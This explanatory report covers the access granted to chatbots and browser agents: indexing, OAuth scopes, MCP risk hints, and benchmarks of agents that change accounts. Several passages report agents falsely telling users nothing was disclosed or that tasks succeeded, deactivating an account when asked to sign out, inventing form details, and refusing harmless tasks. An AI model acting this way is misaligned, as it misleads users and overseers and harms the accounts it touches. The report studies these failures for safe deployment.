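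An index can also contain more than its users expect. According to OpenAI's *Microsoft Teams app with admin-managed sync in ChatGPT*, an administrator can connect Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat system, for a whole organisation without staff setting anything up. ChatGPT then indexes their supported messages and information about the conversations. It may therefore be able to quote a chat that someone had forgotten, even if that person never connected anything. OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT* adds that ChatGPT may use connected apps automatically, even when the user hasn't selected them.

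Both companies limit results to what the user may already open. Microsoft applies this rule to its synced connectors, and OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT* describes the same rule for files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document storage service. This keeps a colleague's private files private, but it doesn't correct permissions that were already too broad. If someone shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company years ago, few employees would have known where to look for it, but now any of them can find it by asking the chatbot about salaries.

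A sensible compromise is to use the index to find a record and then fetch it live before giving its details. The live fetch matters more once the chatbot can make changes, because it might otherwise act on an appointment that has already moved.

### What read-only access leaves exposed

A chatbot with read-only tools can still cause a bad change by misleading the user. For example, someone wrongly told that their dentist is closed on Christmas Eve may cancel the appointment themselves.

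Private data that enters the conversation may also be used outside it. OpenAI says ChatGPT may save information from an app to its memory, unless the app prevents this, and may use it when writing web searches. A detail from a dentist's email could end up in a query to a search engine. On personal plans, OpenAI may also train its models on app data if the user has left the relevant setting on. For business and education customers, it doesn't do so by default. Choosing a stricter permission level only makes ChatGPT ask more often before using its access. To remove access, the user has to disconnect the app or have an administrator disable it.

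A browser agent can reveal private facts through the links it chooses, even when no attacker has hidden instructions in the page. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on websites built for the purpose. In each test, the agent read a private fact on one site, such as the user's subscription plan, and then did a task on a second site. The second site offered an option for each possible plan and a general option that worked equally well. The user had told the agent not to tell any website about their other accounts or personal details.

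The agents chose the option that matched the private fact in 61.1% of sessions. They chose the general option in 31.2%, compared with 87.2% when they did the second task without visiting the first site. The owner of the second site could see the choice in the site's ordinary access log. Opening a help page for one plan takes only a GET request, so the GET-only rule on OpenAI's 2023 browser wouldn't have prevented this.

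The agents often didn't count a click as disclosing information to the website. Claude Sonnet 5 opened a plan's guide and then said it had used the plan's name only "internally to pick the correct guide to open". In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent assured the user that it had disclosed no personal or account information.

Real websites may offer fewer options that are this revealing, so the 61.1% doesn't measure how often agents leak facts in normal use. The rate also depended heavily on the type of fact, with agents often giving away the user's occupation or subscription plan but rarely the name of their bank. They leaked less when the first task didn't require the private fact, largely because they were less likely to write it in their notes. The researchers suggest, but did not test, carrying over only what the next task needs. Starting a new session for each unrelated site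 is a simple way to do this.

### What to check before allowing changes

A good first test is to ask the chatbot questions about the user's accounts that the tester can already answer. Some of the questions should have different answers in different accounts. ChatGPT lets users connect several accounts to some apps, so it may answer "What do I have on Thursday?" from the work calendar when the user meant the personal one. The answer should make clear which account it came from.

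Other questions should involve records that are easy to confuse, such as appointments with the dentist and the hygienist in the same week. The chatbot should give enough detail to identify the record it found, or ask which one the user means. Picking one without doing either is a bad sign, even if the choice is right.

The tester can check whether the data is current by moving a calendar event and immediately asking the chatbot when it is. If the chatbot gives the old time, the connector may be searching a copy of the calendar. Repeating the question every few minutes will show roughly how long the copy takes to update.

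Each answer should also link to the record or page it came from, and the tester should open the links and compare the details, including the dates. The tester can also ask about an appointment that doesn't exist. The chatbot should say that it found nothing. If it gives a time instead, it isn't ready to change the calendar.

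## Deciding what access to grant and which actions are risky

A chatbot that reliably finds the right appointment still needs permission to move it. Someone has to decide how much of the account the connector can access, and then judge how much harm each permitted action could do. The service enforces the access limits, so they hold even when the model makes a mistake. The judgments about harm mostly guide the chatbot's own software, for example on when to ask the user before acting.

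### How a connector gets into an account

Connectors usually get access through OAuth, a standard that lets software use someone's account without knowing the password. When a user connects ChatGPT to their calendar, ChatGPT sends them to the calendar company's website to sign in. The website then lists the scopes ChatGPT is requesting, which are named permissions such as viewing or editing events. If the user approves, the calendar company gives the connector an access token, a string of characters that the connector attaches to every later request. ChatGPT never sees the password, according to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026).

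MCP servers that require a sign-in follow a similar sequence, which Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out in more detail:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server rejects it and names the scope it needs, for example `files:read`.
2. The client looks up which authorisation server issues tokens for this service and opens its page in the user's browser.
3. The user signs in and approves the scopes.
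4. The browser returns to the client with a code, which the client exchanges for an access token.
5. The client repeats its request with the token attached.

The client also has to state which MCP server it is requesting the token for, and each server must reject tokens meant for another server, so a token for the calendar server won't work on the mail server.

The server a token was issued for, though, will usually accept it from anyone who has it. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the service asks for no further proof of identity or intent. OpenAI reduces this risk by using access tokens that expire quickly. It stores a second credential, the refresh token, to get new ones without making the user sign in again. It encrypts the stored tokens and keeps them out of the model's input, so the model can't repeat them in an answer. If something goes wrong, the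 user can revoke the connector's access without changing their password or affecting anything else that uses the account.

A custom MCP server may have none of these protections, because authorisation is optional in MCP. The US National Security Agency warns in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that many implementations have no authentication. Many of the others don't distinguish between creating, reading, updating and deleting. The protocol doesn't require tokens to expire. Before connecting such a server, it's worth asking its developer how long tokens last and how to cancel one.

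### Granting no more than the task needs

The usual rule for choosing scopes is least privilege, which means giving software only the access its task requires. For example, Google's *Restricted scope verification* says an app that occasionally sends email for a user shouldn't request full access to the mailbox. Developers also have a commercial reason to follow this rule, since Google tells them that users more readily approve limited, clearly described scopes.

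Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends starting with low-risk read scopes and adding others when the user first needs them. For example, a calendar connector could start with permission to view events. When the user first asks to move an appointment, the server rejects the request and names the missing scope. The client sends the user back to the approval page and then retries the request. This is a good time to ask because the user knows why the connector needs write access.

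The drawback is that access only accumulates. Each time the client requests a new scope, it requests its earlier ones again too, and the procedure has no step for giving a scope back. A connector that needed write access for one appointment in March may still have it in December.

A developer can also request far too much access by accident. If the server doesn't specify the scope it needs, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. According to the same guidance, that list should contain only the minimum for basic use, and publishing every possible scope is a common mistake. The easiest way to notice an excessive request is to read the approval page before clicking.

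A task may have no single smallest scope. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analysed the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. In about 3% of the Google tasks and 30–33% of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, the API behind Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services, at least two grants were sufficient and neither was contained in the other. For example, two scopes allow a chatbot to read project details in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. One covers 286 operations in 10 services, including some operations that change data. The other is Google's read-only scope, which covers 565 operations in 27 services. For a chatbot that only has to answer questions, the read-only scope seems better unless some of the other services it covers hold confidential data.

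Microsoft rates almost every permission from 1 to 4, but the rating is too coarse to settle many choices between permissions. In the two main types of access, both grants had the same level in 67% and 74% of the pairs where neither was smaller, and in about 61% of the pairs where one was clearly smaller. For example, two level 4 permissions can each let an app list and create permission grants, but one covers 355 of the API's endpoints and the other covers 11. An administrator therefore has to check what each permission covers as well as its level.

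Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the percentages don't show how often a real connector faces such a choice. But they are a reason not to leave the choice to a model. When Xu offered six leading models a mix of small and oversized grants, they avoided the oversized ones in 99% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22% of decisions, another option was at least as good as the one chosen on all four of Xu's measures of risk, which included the number of write operations and services. Xu suggests showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

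Sometimes the least-privileged choice is write access rather than read access. Google's *Restricted Scopes*, which lists the Gmail permissions Google classes as "restricted", includes the one for reading mail but not the one for only sending it. This makes sense because a mailbox may hold years of private correspondence, which a connector that can only send can't see. A dental practice that wants a chatbot to send reminders may not need to let it read the replies.

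### When the smallest scope is still too large

A scope typically covers a type of action, not its details. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to transfer $100 to Bob. The bank can ask the user only whether the agent may make transfers, so approval also covers other amounts and recipients. A scope limited to transfers of up to $500 would still allow the wrong recipient, and a bank can't offer a separate scope for every combination of amount and recipient. Some amounts aren't known in advance, such as "a quarter of my Citi balance". A proposed extension of OAuth lets a grant include exact values, but the user would then have to approve each call separately.

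Sharma and colleagues propose sending the user's request to the bank as well. The bank uses a language model to work out which transfer the request implies, and then accepts only that transfer. If the amount depends on a balance at another bank, that bank signs the figure so that the agent can't alter it. In the researchers' own test, the system accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 calls that they had altered to depart from the task. However, every participating service would need to adopt the system and have access to a language model. The system also assumes that the request is unambiguous, but a request such as "move my dentist appointment to Thursday" doesn't state a time.

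A company can get part of the benefit today by restricting the arguments of each call. OpenAI lets enterprise administrators limit email recipients to approved domains, or file sharing to the company's own domain. ChatGPT receives these limits before it writes a call, so it can explain to the user why a request won't work. The limits apply to ChatGPT and not to the token, which still allows email to anyone. If the service offers its own limits, such as a maximum payment, it makes sense to set those too.

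The NSA gives an example of a scope that is too broad. Users of GitHub's MCP server could give its tools read and write access to all their repositories (software projects), private and public. A malicious or compromised tool could then copy confidential material from a private repository into a public one. Limiting access to one repository would have prevented this.

### Acting as the user or as a separate agent

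In the calendar example, the connector acts as the user, so it can't open anything the user can't. But a manager's account may have access to hundreds of calendars, and the connector may be able to reach all of them. The service may also record the connector's changes under the manager's name, which makes it hard to tell later whether the manager or the connector moved a meeting.

The alternative is to give the agent its own identity. Microsoft distinguishes between delegated permissions, for software that acts for a signed-in user, and application permissions, for software that acts as itself. Granting one kind doesn't grant the other. MCP also allows clients to act on their own behalf. A separate identity can have fewer permissions than any employee, its changes are easy to find in a log, and an administrator can disable it without locking anyone out.

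But an agent with its own identity may have more access than the person using it. If an agent can read every calendar in the company, a trainee could ask it about the director's medical appointments. The agent's software has to check what the trainee may see, because the request identifies only the agent to the calendar service.

For a personal calendar, it is simpler and safer for the chatbot to act as the user. A separate identity suits work that doesn't belong to any one person, such as managing a meeting room's bookings overnight, as long as that identity can access only the room's calendar.

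### The layers of control in ChatGPT

In a company's ChatGPT workspace, a user's request to change data in a third-party service has to pass several checks. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes these as separate controls, which different people may manage.

| Control | Who sets it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Provider authorisation | The user or the service's administrator | Which account and scopes ChatGPT can use |
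| App access | ChatGPT administrator | Who in the workspace can use the app |
| Actions | ChatGPT administrator | Which read and write actions the app offers |
| App permission | ChatGPT administrator or user, depending on the account | When ChatGPT asks before an available action |

With Outlook, for example, a Microsoft administrator may have to approve permission to edit calendars on behalf of the whole organisation. Microsoft's approval screen only lets the administrator accept or cancel the whole request, so the ChatGPT administrator has to remove unwanted permissions before sending it. After approval, ChatGPT still can't move an appointment until the ChatGPT administrator enables that action, and the user may have to reconnect their account.

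The controls are also separate when someone wants to reduce access. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* confirms that choosing a stricter app permission doesn't revoke any access already granted. The calendar company isn't told about the change, and the token keeps its scopes. Switching off an action stops ChatGPT from offering it, but the consent the user gave through the provider also stays in place.

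After disconnecting the account, the user should also check the service's own list of connected apps. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* notes that other connected accounts and company-wide syncing can stay active even then. Information from the app may also remain in old chats and saved memories, which the user has to delete separately.

Access can also grow without anyone approving it again. According to OpenAI's whitepaper, if an administrator enables the whole group of write actions for an app, ChatGPT is set to enable any new ones automatically. The NSA has a similar concern about MCP servers, whose tools can change after approval. OpenAI offers a setting that enables only new read actions, and another that enables no new actions. Either setting is a better default for a service where mistakes can do serious damage.

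### What makes an action risky

Once the connector has access, the next step is to judge each action it can take. OpenAI's guidance says that an action may need additional review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. For a write, it helps to ask five more specific questions:

- Does it change anything? If not, the main risk is what it reveals.
- Can someone undo it? Restoring an appointment is easy if the old time is on record.
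- Is it safe to repeat? An idempotent action has the same effect whether it runs once or several times. Setting an appointment to Thursday at ten is idempotent, but moving it one day later isn't.
- Does it reach other people? They may act on a wrong message before anyone corrects it.
- Does it cost money? This includes indirect costs, such as a fee for cancelling late.

The third question matters because a connection can fail after the calendar makes a change but before its reply reaches the chatbot. The chatbot may then try again. This does no harm if the action is idempotent, but repeating a payment may pay the bill twice.

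### MCP's four hints

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets developers answer some of these questions with four software-readable labels, called hints. A March 2026 post on the MCP blog explains the labels and the value a client should assume when one is missing.

| Hint | What it indicates | Value if missing | What a client might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation if true |
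| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy or overwrite something | True | Show a warning if true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems or people | True | Check the results for untrusted content if true |

By default, a client should be cautious and assume that an unlabelled tool can change and destroy things, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside its own system. However, many servers don't label their tools, and some clients don't apply these defaults strictly.

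A dishonest developer can label a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this problem when reviewing the original proposal, asking how a client could use a label it couldn't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, thought clients should ignore labels from untrusted servers. The specification calls every label a hint and requires clients to treat it as untrusted unless the server is trusted. The Model Context Protocol code reference adds that clients "should never make tool use decisions" based on hints from untrusted servers.

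The blog post replies that "hints inform decisions; contracts enforce them". If a tool must never delete anything, the restriction belongs in its access rights, in network controls or in a sandbox (an isolated environment for running software). The hint can still help a well-behaved client decide when to show a warning. This approach works well for a company that runs its own MCP servers, because it can trust the hints and control access. It is less helpful to someone who installs an unknown server, since most clients treat the installation itself as a sign of trust.

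A label can also mislead when the developer applied it honestly. The post advises developers to set `destructiveHint` to false for tools whose changes are additive rather than destructive. Sending an email only adds a message, so a developer could reasonably label it non-destructive, even though nobody can take it back. The same is true of a payment, and none of the four hints covers cost. A client that shows warnings only for destructive tools could run both without one.

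Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which covers the July revision, lists no changes to these hints. There are now six proposals to change them, which a working group is considering.

### Two simple rules for separating reads from writes

In read-only mode, GitHub's MCP server turns the read-only label from a hint into an enforced rule. GitHub's guide to the server explains that an agent in this mode can read code and discussions but can't push changes. The source code quoted in Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* shows that the server removes every tool without a read-only label before the agent can use it, including any tool that someone forgot to label. GitHub writes both the labels and the filter, so a user who already trusts GitHub doesn't have to trust anyone else.

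About 17% of users have switched the mode on, according to the MCP blog post. Most users may need the chatbot to make changes, or they may never have looked at the setting. The mode is a good choice for anyone who only wants a chatbot to review code. A token without write access is still worth using, because the mode limits the server's tools but not the token's permissions.

OpenAI used a simpler rule for actions in custom GPTs, the successors to the original plugins. Its *Production notes on GPT Actions* says that ChatGPT treats every request other than GET as "consequential" unless the developer specifies otherwise. ChatGPT must ask the user before every consequential action and can't offer an "always allow" button. OpenAI's example is booking and paying for a hotel room.

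Like MCP's defaults, the rule defaults to caution when labels are missing, but it has the same gaps as any rule based on request types. Developers can also override it, so a developer could mark the hotel booking as inconsequential. The rule will soon be obsolete, since OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for custom GPTs.

### Eight actions in mail, calendar and payments

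The table applies the five questions to eight common actions. The risk ratings are judgements, and a company might reasonably change some of them.

| Action | Changes anything? | Can someone undo it? | Safe to repeat? | Reaches others? | Costs money? | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search mail | No | Not needed | Yes | No | No | Read only |
| Save a draft email | Yes | Yes | No, creates a second draft | No | No | Low |
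| Send an email | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | High |
| Set a new time for an appointment without guests | Yes | Yes, with the old time | Yes | No | Not directly | Low |
| Set a new time for a meeting with guests | Yes | Partly | May notify guests twice | Yes | Not directly | Medium |
| List recent payments | No | Not needed | Yes | No | No | Read only |
| Schedule a payment for next week | Yes | Yes, until it goes out | No | Not yet | Not yet | Medium |
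| Pay €80 now | Yes | Only if the money comes back | No | Yes | Yes | High |

The two calendar edits may use the same tool, `update_event`, but the one that affects guests is riskier. An MCP hint applies to the whole tool, so it can't distinguish between the two edits. The harness would have to check whether the event has guests before it runs the call. The working group on hints is considering whether software should evaluate some hints before each call instead of relying on a fixed label.

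The ratings also leave out how sensitive the data is. Searching mail changes nothing, but it may expose more sensitive data than any other action in the table. And two actions can be riskier together than apart, since a chatbot that can both search mail and send it could forward a private message to the wrong person.

### 200 calendar edits and 200 payments

A rough calculation shows how much the type of action matters. The expected loss is the number of actions multiplied by the error rate and the average loss per error. The figures here are illustrative.

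Suppose a chatbot makes 200 calendar edits and 200 payments of €80, and gets 2% of each wrong. That means four errors of each kind on average. If correcting a calendar entry takes a few minutes of someone's time, worth €2, the expected loss is:

200 × 0.02 × €2 = €8

If every wrong payment loses the full amount, the expected loss is:

200 × 0.02 × €80 = €320

The chatbot is equally reliable at both tasks, but the expected loss from payments is 40 times as high. Reducing that loss to €8 would require cutting the error rate to 0.05%, or one wrong payment in 2,000.

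The result depends heavily on the loss per error. The €2 loss applies when someone notices the wrong calendar entry in time. If one of the four errors leads to a missed dentist appointment and a €60 fee, the calendar loss rises to €66. If the company recovers half the money from the wrong payments, the payment loss falls to €160.

A single large error can lose more money than all the others combined. If three wrong payments lose €80 each and a fourth sends the right person €800 instead of €80, the total loss is €960. A limit of €100 per payment would block the fourth payment and reduce the loss to €240, without making the model more accurate.

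If the errors are independent, the chatbot has less than a 2% chance of making all 200 payments correctly. Given these figures, it would be reasonable to let the chatbot edit appointments that have no guests, but let it only read the payment account.

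## Testing whether the chatbot completes the task

The expected loss from write access depends on how often the chatbot gets an action wrong, and a single demonstration is a poor way to measure that. A chatbot that fails half the time still has a 50% chance of moving the dentist appointment correctly in a demonstration. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%.

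### How errors add up over a task

Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to change a booking on a website and gets each step right 99% of the time. If one wrong step spoils the task, and an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at the next, the agent completes the task 0.99^20, or 82%, of the time. At 95% per step, it does so only 36% of the time.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
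|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

Shortening a task therefore helps in much the same way as improving the model. Moving the dentist appointment took three model calls with calendar tools and six through the website. If each call succeeds 95% of the time, that difference alone would raise the task's success rate from 74% to 86%.

The arithmetic fits at least one set of real agents well. For *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) built 65 imitation websites and wrote 369 tasks for them. They divided each task into small units, such as filtering a list with a slider or editing a spreadsheet cell. They tested ten agents that run on small open-weight models, which anyone can download. The agents completed 62% of the tasks that had a single unit. For longer tasks, average success stayed within 3.8 percentage points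 of 0.62^*n*, where *n* is the number of units. This formula gives 38% for two units and 24% for three.

The agents were weakest at dragging and gestures, such as setting a slider or drawing a signature. They succeeded 12.4% of the time, compared with 38.0% for the next-weakest group of skills. In 72% of the failed drags, the agent found the right control but failed during the gesture or just after it. An agent usually plans a drag from one screenshot and sees the new value only when it lets go. The agents that set sliders exactly often used the arrow keys or typed the number instead of dragging. The tasks contained only 17 drags and gestures, so the exact rate is uncertain, but a developer whose booking form has a price slider would do well to add a text field.

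Pham-Dinh and colleagues didn't test the large models behind products like ChatGPT, so the 62% figure doesn't predict how those models would do. The way errors multiply is more likely to apply to them.

Still, steps are not fully independent. An agent that clicks the wrong date may notice the mistake on the next screen and correct it, and so do better than the arithmetic predicts. An early mistake can also make later steps useless. If the agent opens the hygienist's appointment instead of the dentist's, it can carry out every later step correctly and still change the wrong entry.

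A chatbot can do well at each step and still fail the full task. When Pham-Dinh and colleagues trained one model on single skills, its success on one-unit tasks rose from 55.3% to 80.3%, but its success on full tasks rose only from 38.7% to 39.2% because it had learned to stop after the first unit. Adding a planner that gave the trained model one unit at a time raised its success on full tasks to 58.1%. A tester who checks each tool separately could miss this kind of failure.

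### Succeeding on every attempt

An agent that moves an appointment correctly once may fail at the same request the next time, because a model's output varies from run to run. τ-bench, a 2024 test in which agents handle requests from simulated customers, introduced pass^k to measure this. Pass^k is the probability that the agent completes a task on all *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds 90% of the time and the attempts are independent, pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%.

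A similar-looking measure, pass@k, gives the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts, so it rises with more attempts. For the same agent, pass@8 is above 99.99%. This measure is useful for a programmer who can generate eight versions of some code and keep the one that works, but not for sending emails, because the other seven attempts would also be delivered to someone.

To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task *n* times, counts the successes *c*, and works out what share of all possible groups of *k* attempts contains only successes:

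pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. If the agent succeeds on four of five attempts, C(4, 3) is 4 and C(5, 3) is 10, so the estimate of pass^3 for that task is 40%. The tester averages these estimates over all tasks.

The average matters because failures tend to concentrate in particular tasks. Two agents might have the same 90% success rate across ten kinds of calendar request but differ in pass^8. If the first fails one time in ten at every kind, its pass^8 is 43%. If the second always succeeds at nine kinds and always fails at recurring meetings, its pass^8 is 90%. The second agent is much easier to use safely, since an administrator can keep it away from recurring meetings.

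### ClawBench and the final click

Testing an agent on real changes is awkward because an order placed during a test is a real order that someone has to receive. Many tests avoid this problem by using imitation websites or by asking only for information. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses real websites but stops the agent just before it makes the real change. The test, released in April 2026, has 153 everyday tasks on 144 live sites, including ordering food, booking appointments and applying for jobs.

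The test works as follows:

1. A person completes the task while software records the session. The person identifies the final request, the one that would place the order or submit the form.
2. The agent receives the same instruction and works on the live site, using the details of an invented person.
3. The test software watches the browser's outgoing requests. When the agent sends the final request, the software saves its contents and blocks it.
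4. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares the agent's session with the person's and decides whether the agent passed.

The blocking worked in all 153 human runs. The researchers left out tasks they couldn't stop safely by blocking a single request, and tasks that required a phone code or an identity document.

They tested eight models, each in the same harness, OpenClaw, with a limit of 30 minutes per task.

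| Model | Tasks completed | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | $7.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | $1.02 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | $0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | $1.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | $1.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | $3.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | $1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | $0.11 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had scored far higher on older web tests. Sixty-eight of the tasks were not completed by any model, and no task was completed by all of them. The people who recorded the reference runs took a median of about four and a half minutes per task, compared with almost ten minutes for Sonnet 4.6.

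These scores are less precise than their decimal places make them look. An agent could pass without sending the final request, because the judge also accepted some earlier stopping points if the agent had done everything up to them. The eight models passed 215 runs in total, but the software intercepted a final request in only 111, so at least 104 of the passes, nearly half, came without one.

The judge is another source of error. For Sonnet 4.6, the judge passed 51 runs and a human reviewer passed 53, with 47 runs passed by both. For GPT-5.4, the judge passed 10 runs and the reviewer passed 13, and they disagreed on 23 of the 153 verdicts, which means that no run was passed by both. The reported agreement of 85% is high only because both failed most of the runs. GPT-5.4's low score is probably about right, but the judge's verdicts were not useful for identifying which tasks it could do.

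Comparing each run with one person's solution can also penalise an agent for following the instruction. One task asked for a Big Mac and "one 20 pc McNuggets". Sonnet 4.6 put the 20-piece item in its cart and concluded that "both items are correct", but the judge marked it as the wrong product because the person had ordered two boxes of ten. The agent would have failed the task anyway, because its checkout request lacked the cart's ID.

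### What stopped the agents

A success rate of 33.3% doesn't mean that the model made a mistake in the other 66.7%. Zhang and colleagues looked closely at 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failures and gave some of them more than one cause:

| Cause | Failures | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| The site's bot detection | 8 | Blocked access |
| Stuck at login or sign-up | 5 | Mostly access |
| Stopped before the final submission | 7 | Stopping early |
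| Wrong version of a product | 4 | Model error |
| Endless loop on a changing page | 3 | Model error |
| Invented details in a form | 2 | Model error |

Roughly half of these failures involved access. A connector that uses a service's API with the user's consent would avoid most of those access failures, so it should fail less often than two times in three. It wouldn't prevent wrong products or invented details, which are the failures that cause harm. In one case Sonnet 4.6 gave a charity a phone number that wasn't in the user's data, and the judge passed the run.

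The researchers describe the early stops as hesitation before the final step, and six of the eight models did often fail at the confirmation stage. Their main example doesn't fit that explanation well. Sonnet 4.6 had put a cleanser and a serum in the cart at a cosmetics shop and was typing the delivery address when the session ended, after less than three minutes. A fault in the harness seems as likely as hesitation. Either way, failing to place an order usually does less harm than placing a wrong one.

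GPT-5.4 ended 85 of its runs itself. Its median run had four tool calls and no web requests, so in at least half its runs it gave up without loading a page. Zhang and colleagues mention that agents sometimes refused harmless tasks because the tasks had real consequences, but they give no count. Refusals could explain many of these runs, and so could an inability to use the browser tool. Of the other weak models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite went idle in 131 runs, and GLM-5 reached the time limit in 69.

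### The same tasks with different software

Later results suggest that the harness accounted for a good part of the low scores. Ecosyste.ms' *ClawBench*, a copy of the project's documentation from spring 2026, reports that the team reran the tasks with a different harness, Hermes Agent. Sonnet 4.6 rose from 33.3% to 56.9%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 18.3% to 30.1%, and GPT-5.4 from 6.5% to 25.5%. Claude Opus 4.6, which wasn't in the original comparison, reached 61.4%. Live websites change, so the harness may not explain the whole difference, but it is hard to see what else could add more than 23 points to the same model's score on the same tasks. The documentation still gives 33.3% as the top score to date, although the table below that figure lists higher scores.

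A second version of the test has 130 newer tasks on 63 platforms. According to TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench*, software first checks whether the agent sent the right kind of final request, and a language model then judges whether the contents match the instruction. Claude Opus 4.7 sent the right kind of request in 54.6% of tasks. The contents matched in 44.6% of tasks if the judge gave the agent the benefit of the doubt, and in 24.6% if the judge counted anything unclear as wrong. GPT-5.5's corresponding figures were 45.4%, 35.4% and 18.5%. Reports of these models' ClawBench scores need to include the judge's rule, because the stricter rule nearly halves the scores.

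Both models now have successors, which probably do better. The leaderboards may also contain errors. TIGER-Lab lists a model called Owl Alpha in the OpenClaw harness with 48.46% of requests intercepted and 18.46% of tasks passed. The project's documentation reported the same figures, rounded, for GLM-5.1 in Hermes, so one of the labels is probably wrong.

### Reading and writing in Web Bench

ClawBench has only tasks that change something, so it can't show whether these are harder than tasks that only read data. In May 2025, Skyvern, a company that sells a browser agent, and its partner Halluminate published the first large comparison of the two. *Web Bench* describes 5,750 tasks on 452 of the thousand most visited websites in the world. People checked every result, which cost about $3,000 per agent.

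Agents did better than Skyvern had expected on tasks that only involved finding information. On the other tasks they had "a much lower pass rate across the board". The two main causes were that some agents couldn't find or operate the right part of the page, such as the button that closes a pop-up, and that others reported they had finished when they hadn't. For example, an agent would click "Submit" and treat the form as submitted, even though the site had responded with a puzzle to check that the visitor was human.

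The comparison is imperfect because Skyvern's "write" tasks include logging in and downloading files, neither of which changes anything in the user's account. Logging in is also where sites are most likely to stop a bot, so part of the gap between the two groups of tasks comes from differences in access. Skyvern also had a commercial interest in the result. Its own agent came first on the write tasks, and the agents that lacked their own browser ran on Skyvern's infrastructure. However, the company did publish a result that favoured a competitor, since Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best overall.

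The false reports of success are the more useful finding for anyone granting write access, and later research has found the same problem.

### Account settings, where agents do better

Agents can be much more successful at changing things once they are inside an account. *WebSP-Eval* (Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues, Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium 2026) tested eight models on 200 tasks on 28 live websites. The agents had to reject cookies, turn off notifications, make a profile private or sign out old sessions. Gemini 3 Pro completed 84.5% of the tasks when told where to find the setting and 82.5% when not told. Without directions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each completed 61%, and GPT-5.1 completed 44%.

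Two of the models also have scores on the original ClawBench. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 53% of the account tasks without directions, compared with 18.3% on ClawBench. The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro only for repeated trials, on a selection weighted towards difficult tasks. It succeeded in 71% of those attempts, compared with 9.8% on ClawBench.

Most of this difference probably comes from the set-up. Ramesh and colleagues logged the agents in automatically, used software to solve CAPTCHAs, and left out websites that required a second login factor. Their tasks were also short, averaging about five actions. ClawBench's agents often had to create an account and then fill in long forms. A company's connector that is already logged in to one service works under conditions closer to those in Ramesh and colleagues' study.

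Even there, agents often mishandled switches. The researchers tested 62 of the tasks twice, starting once with the setting on and once with it off. If the user asks to turn off marketing emails and they are already off, the agent should leave the switch alone, because clicking it would turn them on. Gemini 3 Pro handled both situations correctly in 47 of the 62 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 20 and GPT-5.1 in 10. Unlike a click, a tool call that sets the value to "off" would be idempotent, so repeating it would leave the setting off.

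Other errors came from the layout of a particular site. On the games shop Steam, Gemini 3 Pro turned off the right two settings but didn't scroll down to "Save Changes", so the site never stored the changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the worst mistake by deactivating a Pinterest account when someone asked it to sign out.

The researchers examined 288 real failures by hand and classed 135 of them (47%) as cases where the agent wrongly judged its actions successful. The share varied widely between models. A tester or user who relied on the agent's closing message would have missed many of these failures.

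Ramesh and colleagues also ran part of the test three times, which shows how far repeated attempts are from being independent. They chose all the tasks that a model had failed the first time, plus up to two successes per website, so the success rates are lower than for the full test.

| Model | Success per attempt | pass^3 if attempts were independent | Measured pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 36% | 51% |
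| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 10% | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33% | 4% | 13% |

All three models succeeded on all three attempts more often than they would have if the attempts were independent, because each model nearly always completed some tasks and nearly always failed others, like the agent that can't handle recurring meetings. This is fairly good news for a company with a narrow use in mind, which can test its own tasks and keep the reliable ones. Yet even Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded all three times on only about half of the selected tasks.

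### Scores for newer models

The newest models do much better on the older tests. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which covers the revised version of the desktop test OSWorld, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the leading agent at 90.2% on 1 August 2026. In response, researchers have introduced longer tasks, on which scores are lower.

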